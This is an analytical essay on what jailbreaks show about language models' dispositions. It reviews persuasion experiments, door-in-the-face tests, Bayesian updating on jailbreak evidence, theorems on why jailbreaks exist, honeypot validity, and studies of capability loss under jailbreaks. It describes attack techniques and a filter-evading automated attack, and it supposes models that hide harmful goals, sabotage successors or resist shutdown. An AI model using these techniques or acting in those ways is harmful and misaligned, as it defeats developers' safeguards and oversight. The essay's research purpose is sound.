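Hypnosis seems to offer a different excuse, that the person wasn't themselves. The psychologists Lloyd Rowland, in 1939, and Paul Young, in 1952, reported that hypnotised people would reach for a dangerous snake, take a coin out of strong acid with their bare hands, and throw the acid at an assistant. The same people had been horrified when asked about such acts while awake. Hypnosis appeared to have released behaviour they would normally have prevented. But Orne (1962), in *Antisocial behavior and hypnosis*, considered it unresolved whether hypnosis could make people act against their morals, because the reports often contradicted one another.

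Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, added the proper comparison group that earlier studies had lacked. They replicated Young's result with hypnotised people, then gave the same instructions to people who were pretending to be hypnotised and to people who were awake. Both groups did the same things about as readily. The participants seem to have assumed, correctly, that a university researcher wouldn't let anyone get hurt. Their acts were therefore weak evidence about the effects of hypnosis and about whether they were willing to injure someone.

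The jailbreaks that look most like hypnosis tell the model to be someone else, and people excuse its answers as they excuse a hypnotized person's acts, by saying that the usual character was absent. Orne and Evans's result is a reason to check whether the instruction had any effect. If the model gives the same answer to a plain request on another attempt, a change of persona isn't needed to explain it.

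Jailbreaks that use machine-generated strings of apparent nonsense have no human counterpart. A hypnotist speaks in sentences the subject understands, and no known sequence of meaningless syllables makes a chemist recite a recipe he has just refused to give. A drug might be the nearest comparison, and observers would suspend judgement about the character of someone who had been drugged. But a drug bypasses a person's understanding of what others say, while a nonsense string reaches the model the same way as any other request, so the failure is in how the model reads.

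### Whether a sound character must hold under every pressure

In all five cases, observers try to separate what a person is like from what they did on one occasion. Philosophers have a similar problem with physical objects. A glass packed in foam may not break when struck, but it is still fragile. Mark Johnston coined the term "masking" for this in 1992. Such cases refute the simplest definition of fragility, that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break when struck.

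A defender of the model can say that a jailbreak masks its disposition to refuse, as packing foam masks the fragility of a glass, and that the masking stops when the conversation ends. A critic can reply that the model is disposed to give harmful answers, that refusal training masks this disposition, and that the jailbreak removes the mask. Both accounts predict that the model will refuse before the jailbreak, comply during it and refuse again afterwards.

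The foam around a packed glass is clearly a separate object, but refusal training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask its dispositions. Only the prompt is clearly separate from the model, which slightly favours the defender's claim that a jailbreak masks the model's disposition to refuse. But this also makes the defence too easy, since anyone could describe every harmful answer as a masked refusal.

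David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a definition in 2008 that limits this argument. On their account, an object has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A glass that survived almost every blow without packing wouldn't be fragile. For a model, this is close to the definition of a propensity, and it requires the defender to say which requests count. A model that refused nearly all harmful requests written by ordinary users, but very few of those written by skilled attackers, would have a disposition to refuse only within the first group.

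Some people would say that they can't do certain things, not just that they would refuse in a high proportion of cases. In his 1993 paper "Moral Incapacity", Bernard Williams examined what someone means when she considers, for example, betraying a friend and concludes "I can't". She means that who she is rules it out, not that she would fail if she tried, since she knows how to do it. Williams contrasted this with inabilities that would make even a determined attempt fail, such as being unable to swallow a disgusting food.

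Moral incapacity thus assumes the ability to do the act, so a jailbreak can't disprove it merely by showing that the model can produce a nerve agent recipe. Tricking the model wouldn't disprove it either, since a person who could never knowingly betray a friend might still do so by accident. But if a model registers that a request is for that recipe and answers because the request is in another language, it lacks this incapacity and has at most a strong tendency to refuse.

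A good person can lack moral incapacities in this strict sense, or be wrong about having them. The duress defence can excuse people who give in when most others would have, and Milgram's results suggest that many decent people give in to pressure much weaker than a threat at gunpoint. Aristotle thought that a few acts were so bad that a person should die rather than commit them, and helping with mass murder would presumably be among them. So a person can have a sound character without resisting every pressure, though they should resist almost any pressure to commit the worst acts.

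These allowances are for pressures that frighten people, wear them down or give them an apparent reason, and a change of file format does none of this. If a person refused to say aloud how to make a poison but wrote out the recipe when handed a form with a box for it, people would wonder whether she had understood the form or had ever objected. They wouldn't conclude that she had cracked under pressure. So jailbreaks that only change the format may be worse evidence about a model's character than a long campaign of persuasion, though they are better evidence that its refusals are narrow. In any case, developers need more than a model with a sound character, because an attacker can rerun it thousands of times and keep the one answer that helps.

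### The Wharton persuasion experiments

Researchers at the Wharton business school tested whether pressure that works on people also works on models. They included Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose book *Influence* sets out seven principles of persuasion. People are more likely to agree to a request if it comes from an authority, if they have already agreed to something similar (commitment), if they like the person asking, if they owe a favour (reciprocity), if time or supply is short (scarcity), if others are doing the same (social proof), or if they share an identity with the person asking (unity).

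In a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The model complied with 33.3% of control prompts and 72.0% of persuasive ones. Persuasion had a weaker effect in a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, partly because that model sometimes complied or refused almost every time, whatever the prompt.

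The main study in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used three newer models that reason before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each conversation, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Another language model graded the answers as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (ρ ≈ 0.73).

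Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effects by principle were uneven:

| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. The rise could be much larger in individual cases. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that an appeal to family ties raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about one steroid from 6% to 66%.

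The overall rates don't measure how often these models help ordinary users make drugs. The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained, because they could not have detected an effect of persuasion at either extreme. They also warn against ranking the principles, since each result depends on how they wrote the prompt. The graders looked for specific quantities, temperatures and yields, but an answer can include these and still be wrong.

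Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet. The nearest later test is Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied a technique the Wharton team had left out. A person makes a request so large that the other refuses, then asks for something smaller. In the original field experiment, published in 1975, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 fairly harmless questions, each asking for a critical opinion about a type of institution. It worked on four Anthropic models, most strongly on Claude Opus 5, which rose from 29.3% to 65.8%. It backfired on three others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The remaining two hardly changed. The technique produced no significant gain for any model on requests that models had refused in public safety tests.

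The technique backfired on some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, even though all seven of Cialdini's principles had raised that model's compliance in the Wharton study. A model can therefore respond to one technique as people do and respond in the opposite way to another.

### From similar behaviour to similar causes

Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that they act as if they had human motives, but don't claim that a model feels flattered. They tentatively suggest that models learn this behaviour from training text, which contains many scenes of people deferring to experts or returning favours, and from human raters, who later reward polite and cooperative answers. If that is right, a persuasive prompt works because it resembles the beginning of a scene that usually ends in agreement.

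Some finer details of how models respond to persuasion also look human. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance falls sharply when a newer model detects the tactic, much as people resist a salesman once they notice his technique. They also say that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommends it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This would fit a model that has learned about influence from text about people. However, the social proof prompts in their preliminary study cited how many other language models had complied, and a high figure raised compliance with the lidocaine request from 1.0% to 17.5%. The difference between citing people and citing AIs may therefore be specific to particular models.

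Other details look much less human. In the preliminary study, compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven control prompts, which all made the same request without the persuasive element. Incidental wording mattered more than most of the principles. People are sensitive to wording too, but a person who almost never explained a drug synthesis after one neutral opening and almost always did after another would be unusual.

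Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows that a model can reproduce a famous human result because the prompt names the experiment, a cue the original participants didn't have. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants judged which of several lines matched another in length after actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time. Bose gave three models a written version of the task, and they almost never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Naming it raised the conformity rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B to 83.3%, but the other two models, both Llama models, still hardly ever conformed. In some replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer before choosing the wrong one.

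The model may have recognised the experiment and produced the behaviour that made the experiment famous, though Bose notes that the name may also have worked as an instruction to conform. Neither explanation involves a wish to fit in. A psychologist who saw only the 83.3% would conclude that the model was unusually conformist, and would be wrong about how it behaves in any group that isn't labelled an Asch experiment.

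The same doubt applies to the obedience results. Milgram's experiment is at least as famous as Asch's, and a model could recognise it from the rising voltages even if the prompt didn't name it. An agent that goes to 450 volts may be obeying the experimenter, or it may be repeating an outcome it has read about many times. To tell these apart, Ben-Zion's team could keep the chain of command and the escalating harm but move them to an unfamiliar setting, much as Bose replaced Asch's lines with invented symbols. Bose's change more than halved gpt-oss-120B's conformity, to 39.2%.

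## How often harm occurs by default and under attack

A court has to judge a defendant from a handful of acts, but a tester can run a model many thousands of times and count how often it does harm. The count depends heavily on who chose the inputs. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces a harmful output when it receives the input x. The default rate is the average of p(x) over a stated distribution D of ordinary inputs:

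default rate = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D.

The elicited rate is p(x*), where x* is an input that someone found by searching for one that works.

The default rate is defined over a particular distribution of conversations. The same model may have one rate among schoolchildren doing homework and another among chemists, so the figure means little unless the tester reports whose conversations it averages. The elicited rate also depends on the attacker's search, including how many inputs the attacker tried.

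### One in a million and one in two

Suppose a model has a default rate of one harmful conversation in a million, and users hold ten million conversations with it. On average, ten of those conversations will contain a harmful output. A developer who tried 1,000 ordinary conversations before release would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing no harm.

Now suppose an attacker finds a prompt that produces harm half the time, which is 500,000 times the default rate. Since log₂(500,000) ≈ 19, the attack has shifted the probability by about 19 bits, the information in 19 yes-or-no answers. The attacker supplied those bits by trying inputs and keeping what worked. Reporting only that the model "gave harmful answers in 50% of attempts" omits the attacker's contribution.

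Part of the shift occurs because the attacker asks for a dangerous recipe, which ordinary users hardly ever do. If the plain request gets a harmful answer one time in a thousand, then asking accounts for a factor of 1,000 (10 bits) and the special wording for the remaining factor of 500 (9 bits). To isolate the effect of the jailbreak, a tester also needs the rate on plain harmful requests. The Wharton researchers' control prompts provided something close to this, and persuasion raised compliance above the control rate by only about half a bit.

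Ratios of probabilities work poorly when rates are high, because no attack can double a rate of 60%. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compares odds instead. On that scale, going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% is roughly a doubling. The invented attack changes the odds by a factor of a million, or 20 bits.

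An average also hides how the harm is spread across inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p(x) the elicitation probability of a query and derive two measures from it for a deployment with n queries:

worst-query risk = max p(xᵢ)

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ)).

If each of the ten million conversations carried the same one-in-a-million risk of harm, the worst-query risk would be one in a million, and the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output, would be about 99.995%. If instead one input in a million always produced harm and the others never did, the default rate and the aggregate risk would be the same, but the worst-query risk would almost certainly be 1. Anyone who found such an input could use it repeatedly.

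Jones and colleagues use this to predict failures that a small test misses. They convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it. They tried this on Claude models from 2024 with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks that assumption, so the forecast is weak evidence of what a determined search would find.

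### Updating on a jailbreak

How much should a successful jailbreak raise anyone's confidence that a model has a harmful goal? Let G be the hypothesis that it has one and J the observation that a jailbreak succeeded. Bayes' rule gives

P(G | J) = P(J | G)·P(G) / [P(J | G)·P(G) + P(J | not G)·P(not G)].

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior probability of a harmful goal is 1%, and that the jailbreak works with probability 0.9 on a model with the goal and 0.6 on a model without it. Then

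P(G | J) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.594) ≈ 1.5%.

The jailbreak hardly changes the estimate, because it was likely to work whether or not the model had the goal. Now suppose that the model does serious harm during ordinary use, without being asked to. If the probability of this is 0.2 with the goal and 0.001 without it, the same calculation raises the probability that the model has the goal from 1% to 67%. Unprompted harm is less likely than a successful jailbreak in both cases, but the goal makes it 200 times more likely, while it makes a successful jailbreak only 1.5 times more likely.

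These results move a lot when the inputs do:

| Observation | Prior | Probability with the goal | Probability without it | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak succeeds | 1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak succeeds on a model that rarely yields | 1% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 15% |
| Jailbreak succeeds, but the goal makes the model refuse more | 1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| Unprompted harm | 1% | 0.2 | 0.001 | 67% |
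| Unprompted harm, with a lower prior | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.001 | 17% |
| Unprompted harm, where accidents are common | 1% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 9% |

Making jailbreaks harder probably doesn't make a successful one much better evidence of a harmful goal. Hardening likely lowers the probability of success both for models with the goal and for models without it, which leaves the ratio about the same. The 15% for a model that rarely yields would be a reason to think otherwise only if hardening had no effect on models with the goal. The last row also applies to unprompted harm. If agents often do harm by accident, for example by deleting a database after misreading an instruction, then unprompted harm is poor evidence of a harmful goal.

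A successful jailbreak can be evidence against a harmful goal if the model is concealing it. Such a model would have a reason to refuse jailbreaks, since a clean record keeps it in use and a harmful answer to a stranger may not serve the goal. With the table's figures for that case, a successful jailbreak lowers the probability of the goal to 0.5%, and a failed one raises it to 1.7%. The model would presumably also avoid unprompted harm while it expected to be caught. Even without concealment, the absence of unprompted harm is only weak evidence against the goal. If a model with the goal had a 0.2 chance of showing it during the trial, seeing no sign of it lowers the probability of the goal only from 1% to 0.8%.

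Multiple successful jailbreaks are not independent evidence that a model has a harmful goal, because a single narrow habit of refusing would explain them all. Ten independent successes, each 1.5 times as likely when the model has the goal, would raise the probability that it has the goal from 1% to 37%. But after the first success, the others are mostly evidence that the habit is narrow.

Nobody knows the true probabilities. Testers could estimate the 0.6 by attacking models they have good reason to think harmless. To estimate the 0.9 and the 0.2, they would need models known to have harmful goals. Models deliberately trained to have such goals may not behave like one that acquired them by accident.

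### Proofs that jailbreaks exist

There is a theoretical argument that, for an attacker with enough room to write, a jailbreak should work on harmless models far more than 60% of the time. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved (P₋) and one well-behaved (P₊):

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

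The weight α is the ill-behaved source's share before any prompt, and safety training may have made it tiny. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a behaviour such as politeness.

The theorem requires α to be greater than zero. It also requires the ill-behaved source to have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Finally, the two sources have to stay distinguishable. When the ill-behaved source writes a text, the logarithm of the ratio between each new sentence's probability under that source and its probability under the other must on average exceed some β > 0. If all this holds, then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and the prompt needs no more sentences than

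(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The proof rests on Bayes' rule again, this time with the prompt as the evidence. After a prompt s, the odds of the ill-behaved source are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

An attacker raises the odds of the ill-behaved source by a factor of roughly e^β with each sentence that this source would readily produce and the other would not. If α, the ill-behaved source's initial share, is one in a million and β is 5, about three such sentences make the odds even. If the ill-behaved source were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences.

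Wolf and colleagues suggest, from experiments on Llama models, values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε = 0.1, these values give prompts of one to seven sentences. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned to be disagreeable, in place of the ill-behaved source. Prompts sampled from the copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences.

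Common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt, but they don't make the attack impossible. A fixed safety instruction at the start increases the length needed in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the transcript and shifts the odds back towards the well-behaved source, so the attacker has to write more. Sampling n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β sentences to the prompt needed.

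The theorem guarantees only that the model's average score falls to about γ, the average it assumes for the ill-behaved source. Suppose that source is abusive in 60% of its sentences (score −1) and perfectly polite in the other 40% (score +1). Its average is −0.2, and the theorem doesn't guarantee anything worse. It guarantees near-certain bad behaviour only when γ is close to −1. People often read it as a proof that an attacker can make any possible behaviour almost certain. The paper's abstract encourages this reading with its claim that prompts can trigger any behaviour of finite probability "with probability that increases with the length of the prompt".

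The result from Wolf and colleagues also requires that the behaviour come from a source that behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest. A tiny probability isn't enough, because a language model gives almost every string of text a probability above zero, and most strings don't belong to such a source. Wolf and colleagues leave to future work the question of how far real models divide up in this way. Their result covers only the model itself, not a filter that blocks harmful text before it reaches the user.

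In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide the prompt, rather than the model, into a concept and a query. The concept is the content of the request, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and the query is the wording around it, such as "tell me how to". The attacker may change only the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible and that the query only changes their probabilities. They also assume that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, which is the ability reading in mathematical form.

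A model counts as jailbroken on a concept if its harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. The attacker can move the model's distribution over its n possible answers by at most a distance ε. The theorem then says that the attacker finds a working prompt with probability at least

1 − κ(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a grows with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor κ measures how densely training packs models into the region that the attacker can't reach, compared with an even spread. The probability is over the models that training might have produced, so it isn't the success rate of repeated attempts on one model.

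Su and colleagues' claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable depends on κ. If a + ε√(n − 1) is 2 and κ is 10, the attacker succeeds with probability at least 77%. If κ is 50, the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing. So if developers could train models to sit deep inside the safe region, the theorem would not show that those models can be jailbroken. Su and colleagues also intend the threshold p to be very small. At p = 0.001, a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 counts as jailbroken, which is a serious failure for a nerve agent recipe but far from near-certain compliance.

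They trace part of the problem to a standard training penalty that keeps the new model close to the earlier one, so any harmful answer the earlier model could give remains possible. As a remedy, they kept the new model close to the earlier model's responses to a safety-worded version of each harmful prompt. Average attack success on one benchmark fell from 42% to 37%, a small change in the direction their account predicts.

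Neither theorem assumes that the model has goals, so both apply to a model without any, as long as it can still produce harmful text. The more closely real models fit the theorems' assumptions, the closer P(J | not G) is to P(J | G), and the weaker a successful jailbreak is as evidence about G.

### Which inputs should count

An attacker who optimises the input enough can probably get any current model to produce almost any short text. If so, we can't test for misalignment by checking whether any input leads to harm, because every model would fail. Some inputs have to count for less than others, and it is hard to say which.

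Counting only inputs that look like something a person might write would exclude machine-generated gibberish, but it would not exclude every input that is very unlikely to occur in practice. *Automation collapse*, an essay on using AI systems to automate safety research, describes one system testing another by building honeypots, situations designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. If the tested model is mostly aligned but not resistant to jailbreaks, a search through paraphrases and synonyms of a harmless prompt may turn up one that makes it misbehave. This "fake honeypot" looks like something that could happen naturally but is very unlikely to, and the essay calls it invalid evidence.

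A 20-word prompt with three interchangeable choices for each word has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions. If the model fails on one version in a billion, a search through all of them will find three or four that make it fail. Each will read like an ordinary sentence, but hardly any user will ever type one.

A commenter under the essay asked why the jailbreak didn't count as realistic, given that it was close to a realistic prompt. The reply was that the jailbreak is real but may not be much evidence of "intentional misalignment by a model". It is enough information for a developer who would reject any model that can be jailbroken, but a false alarm for one who would accept such a model if its intentions were good.

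Weighting each input by how often it occurs would deal with the synonyms, but that just gives the default rate, which largely ignores the rare inputs that testers most want to find. For example, an agent might work honestly for months but sabotage its successor if it ever had access to the training code with nobody reviewing its work. That situation may come up once a year, so it adds almost nothing to the average, yet the sabotage would be the clearest possible evidence that the model has a harmful goal. Searching for such inputs is the only practical way to discover this behavior before it happens.

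Another clue is whether a jailbroken model gives one bad answer and then returns to normal, or keeps choosing harmful steps, as an agent carrying out a long plan would have to. But a powerful jailbreak might also start a long run of harmful steps, so persistence alone doesn't show that the model has a harmful goal. One also has to ask whether the model would have got into that state without an attacker.

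Järviniemi and colleagues learn more by studying what makes the behaviour change. Suppose researchers build a scenario in which a model resists being shut down. The model might have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the scenario might exploit its lack of adversarial robustness, in which case a similar effort could have produced any other behaviour. To distinguish these explanations, Järviniemi and colleagues vary whether the model is under threat and measure how much the odds of misbehaviour change.

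This comparison is unreliable if the researchers have already tuned the scenario. Suppose they start with a threat to the model, see no misbehaviour, and adjust the wording until some appears. If they then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably decline whatever its cause, because they chose the wording that worked with the threat present, and almost any change will weaken its effect. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They faced the same problem because their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour. To avoid favouring the version with the threat, they tested each adjustment on randomly chosen versions of the scenario and randomly chosen models.

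They applied the method to 23 models in 11 scenarios, varying six strategic factors, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals, and six others, such as irrelevant filler text and instructions to act independently. The two groups of factors explained the misbehaviour about equally well, whereas a model that misbehaved mainly to pursue a goal should have responded more to the strategic ones. They acknowledge that dividing the factors into these groups was a judgement call. Benchmarks that apply pressure without a jailbreak, such as *PropensityBench* (2025) and *Instrumental Choices* (2026), also vary the circumstances to see what leads to misbehaviour.

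It is reasonable to count an input as evidence of a harmful goal if the harm persists when the tester paraphrases the input and shrinks when the tester removes whatever the model stood to gain. The fake honeypot fails this test because replacing a word with a synonym makes the harm disappear. A role-play jailbreak may still work when paraphrased, but the model usually has nothing to gain from its answer, so the jailbreak shows little more than that the model's refusal is narrow.

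### Tendencies that a prompt can move

Both rates count outputs, so they depend on which situations were included. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to estimate the underlying tendency instead. In their two-curve formula, success rises steadily with capability but peaks inside a band of propensity, from l to u. When the band is narrow, the plain product of the two curves no longer gives a probability near one half at the edges. They therefore replace the steepness a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, and set the scaling factor A to 1/σ(a′r)². These corrections make the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at its edges, however narrow it is. For a band from −2 to 4 with a = 1, the probability of success is 1 when the strength of the tendency, θ, is 1, about 52% when θ = 4, and less than 2% when θ = 7. If u goes to infinity, no tendency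 is too strong, and the formula becomes the one for capability.

They measured a propensity by giving a model questions with known bands and finding the value of θ that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They did this for twelve models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and again with seven system prompts that pushed the model towards levels from −3 to +3. The four propensities were preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge.

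The prompts changed the measured propensities substantially. The correlation between the level specified in the prompt and the measured level was 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Some models followed the prompts less closely. The correlation for sociability was only 0.12 in Nemo, an Nvidia model, and 0.60 in GPT-4o. The models also differed when they had no system prompt. Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking, at −2.79, while several others were close to neutral.

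A propensity measured under a prompt therefore reflects both the model's starting point and how easily the prompt moves it. A jailbreak's success rate also combines the two. But these four tendencies, which include a preference for red, are not harms, and developers don't train models to resist them. Refusal should be harder to move, at least in models whose developers have worked on it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that their framework could test how well a model resists such pressure. For refusal, a tester would record θ with no pressure and then under increasing pressure, which would measure the model's default tendency and its resistance to attack separately.

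## What jailbroken models can actually do

An attack success rate depends on what the grader counts as a success, and many early graders counted any reply that wasn't a refusal. Researchers reported, for example, that translating requests into a language with few speakers worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and they printed part of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Replies like these don't even show that the model can do what the user asked, since it hasn't done it.

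### Willingness and ability

Souly and colleagues built a grader that rates how useful an answer would be to an attacker. A language model reads the question and the answer and gives three ratings, which combine as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The researchers compared StrongREJECT with five paid human labellers on 1,361 answers. It overrated the answers by 0.01 on average, while a grader that only searched for stock refusal phrases overrated them by 0.48.

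Most of the 37 jailbreaks tested on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B scored poorly under the stricter grader. An attacker who picked the best jailbreak for each question would still have averaged at least 0.95, though taking the highest of 37 scores also includes some grading errors.

The researchers suspected that jailbreaks were making the models less capable. This is hard to check on an ordinary model, because the same prompt affects both whether the model answers and how well. So they ran two experiments in which refusal wasn't an issue. They sent jailbroken versions of forbidden questions to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, and they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at stopping ordinary models from refusing tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

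The damage to the models' abilities is fairly clear, but its link with their willingness to comply is less certain. Souly and colleagues measured refusals in these experiments by searching for refusal phrases, a method their own comparison had found unreliable. A jailbreak that makes a model incoherent also keeps it from writing a recognisable refusal, so some responses that counted as willing may only have been incoherent.

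### The jailbreak tax in 2025

StrongREJECT rates how convincing an answer is, but a convincing answer can be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and making models treat them as forbidden. They gave Llama models a standing instruction to refuse these tasks or fine-tuned them on examples of refusal. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. A matching set about unicorns and magic potions let them exclude questions that the model got wrong merely because the subject was odd.

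They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀,

where A₀ is the accuracy of the original model and A₁ the accuracy of the jailbroken one, counting only the questions it answered. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a worker earned 20 kilograms more cargo than a colleague. It refused when the cargo became contraband, and after a jailbreak it answered 7 kilograms.

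The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. The largest was 92%, on mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of grade-school problems, and an attack in which a second model rewrites the request removed up to 91% of that accuracy, which would leave it solving about 8%. Other attacks, including one that simply told the model to disregard its standing instruction, caused almost no loss. The model had therefore kept its ability, and the loss came from the method of attack. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

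Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack worked and how much accuracy the model lost (the "jailbreak tax"). The tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter Llama as on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

### The 2026 remeasurement

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about capable models. The study applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, using five science benchmarks, most of them in biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the request in some way. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort.

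The table gives those two models' accuracy on each benchmark. The benchmarks are ordered by the models' average gain, in percentage points, from reasoning before they answer.

| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (facts relevant to bioweapons) | 1 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 7 | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
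| VCT Text (practical virology) | 7 | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 17 | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 25 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Nearly two-thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks, it lost only about 3.5%. The 33.1% figure for Haiku 4.5 understates its loss, because random guessing among four options gets a quarter of the answers right. On GPQA Diamond, the jailbreaks reduced its lead over guessing from about 40 percentage points to 14, a drop of almost two-thirds.

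Much of the difference between the models seems to come from how well they read codes. In a sample of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found that success at decoding the question correlated strongly with success at answering it (r = 0.793), and an Opus model could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks that used no code reduced the stronger models' performance only slightly.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The researchers suggest that handling a complicated prompt uses capacity the model needs to work through a problem, but they didn't test this, and five benchmarks are too few to settle it. Prompt length might instead explain the loss on CloningScenarios, where the typical jailbreak added about 16,000 tokens (short pieces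 of text) to each question, at least seven times as many as on any other benchmark.

The disagreement with the 2025 study is smaller than it looks. The attacks that did the most damage in 2025 had a second model rewrite the request, which can drop details that even a better model can't recover. All 28 jailbreaks in 2026 use fixed templates, which leave the question intact, and a better model can learn to decode it. Nikolić and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from a single generation, whereas Anthropic's models differed in much more than size. More capable models therefore probably lose less to coded requests, but it is still unclear whether this holds for every kind of jailbreak.

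Most of the 28 jailbreaks in the average now fail against the filters that Anthropic runs on its strongest models. A few still get past the filters often, but only one of them, an attack that finds its wording by automated search, does so while lowering the model's accuracy only slightly. It got past the filters on 92–100% of 25 harmful prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. That 2% is more relevant than the 7.7% average for estimating what a skilled attacker could get from a model today.

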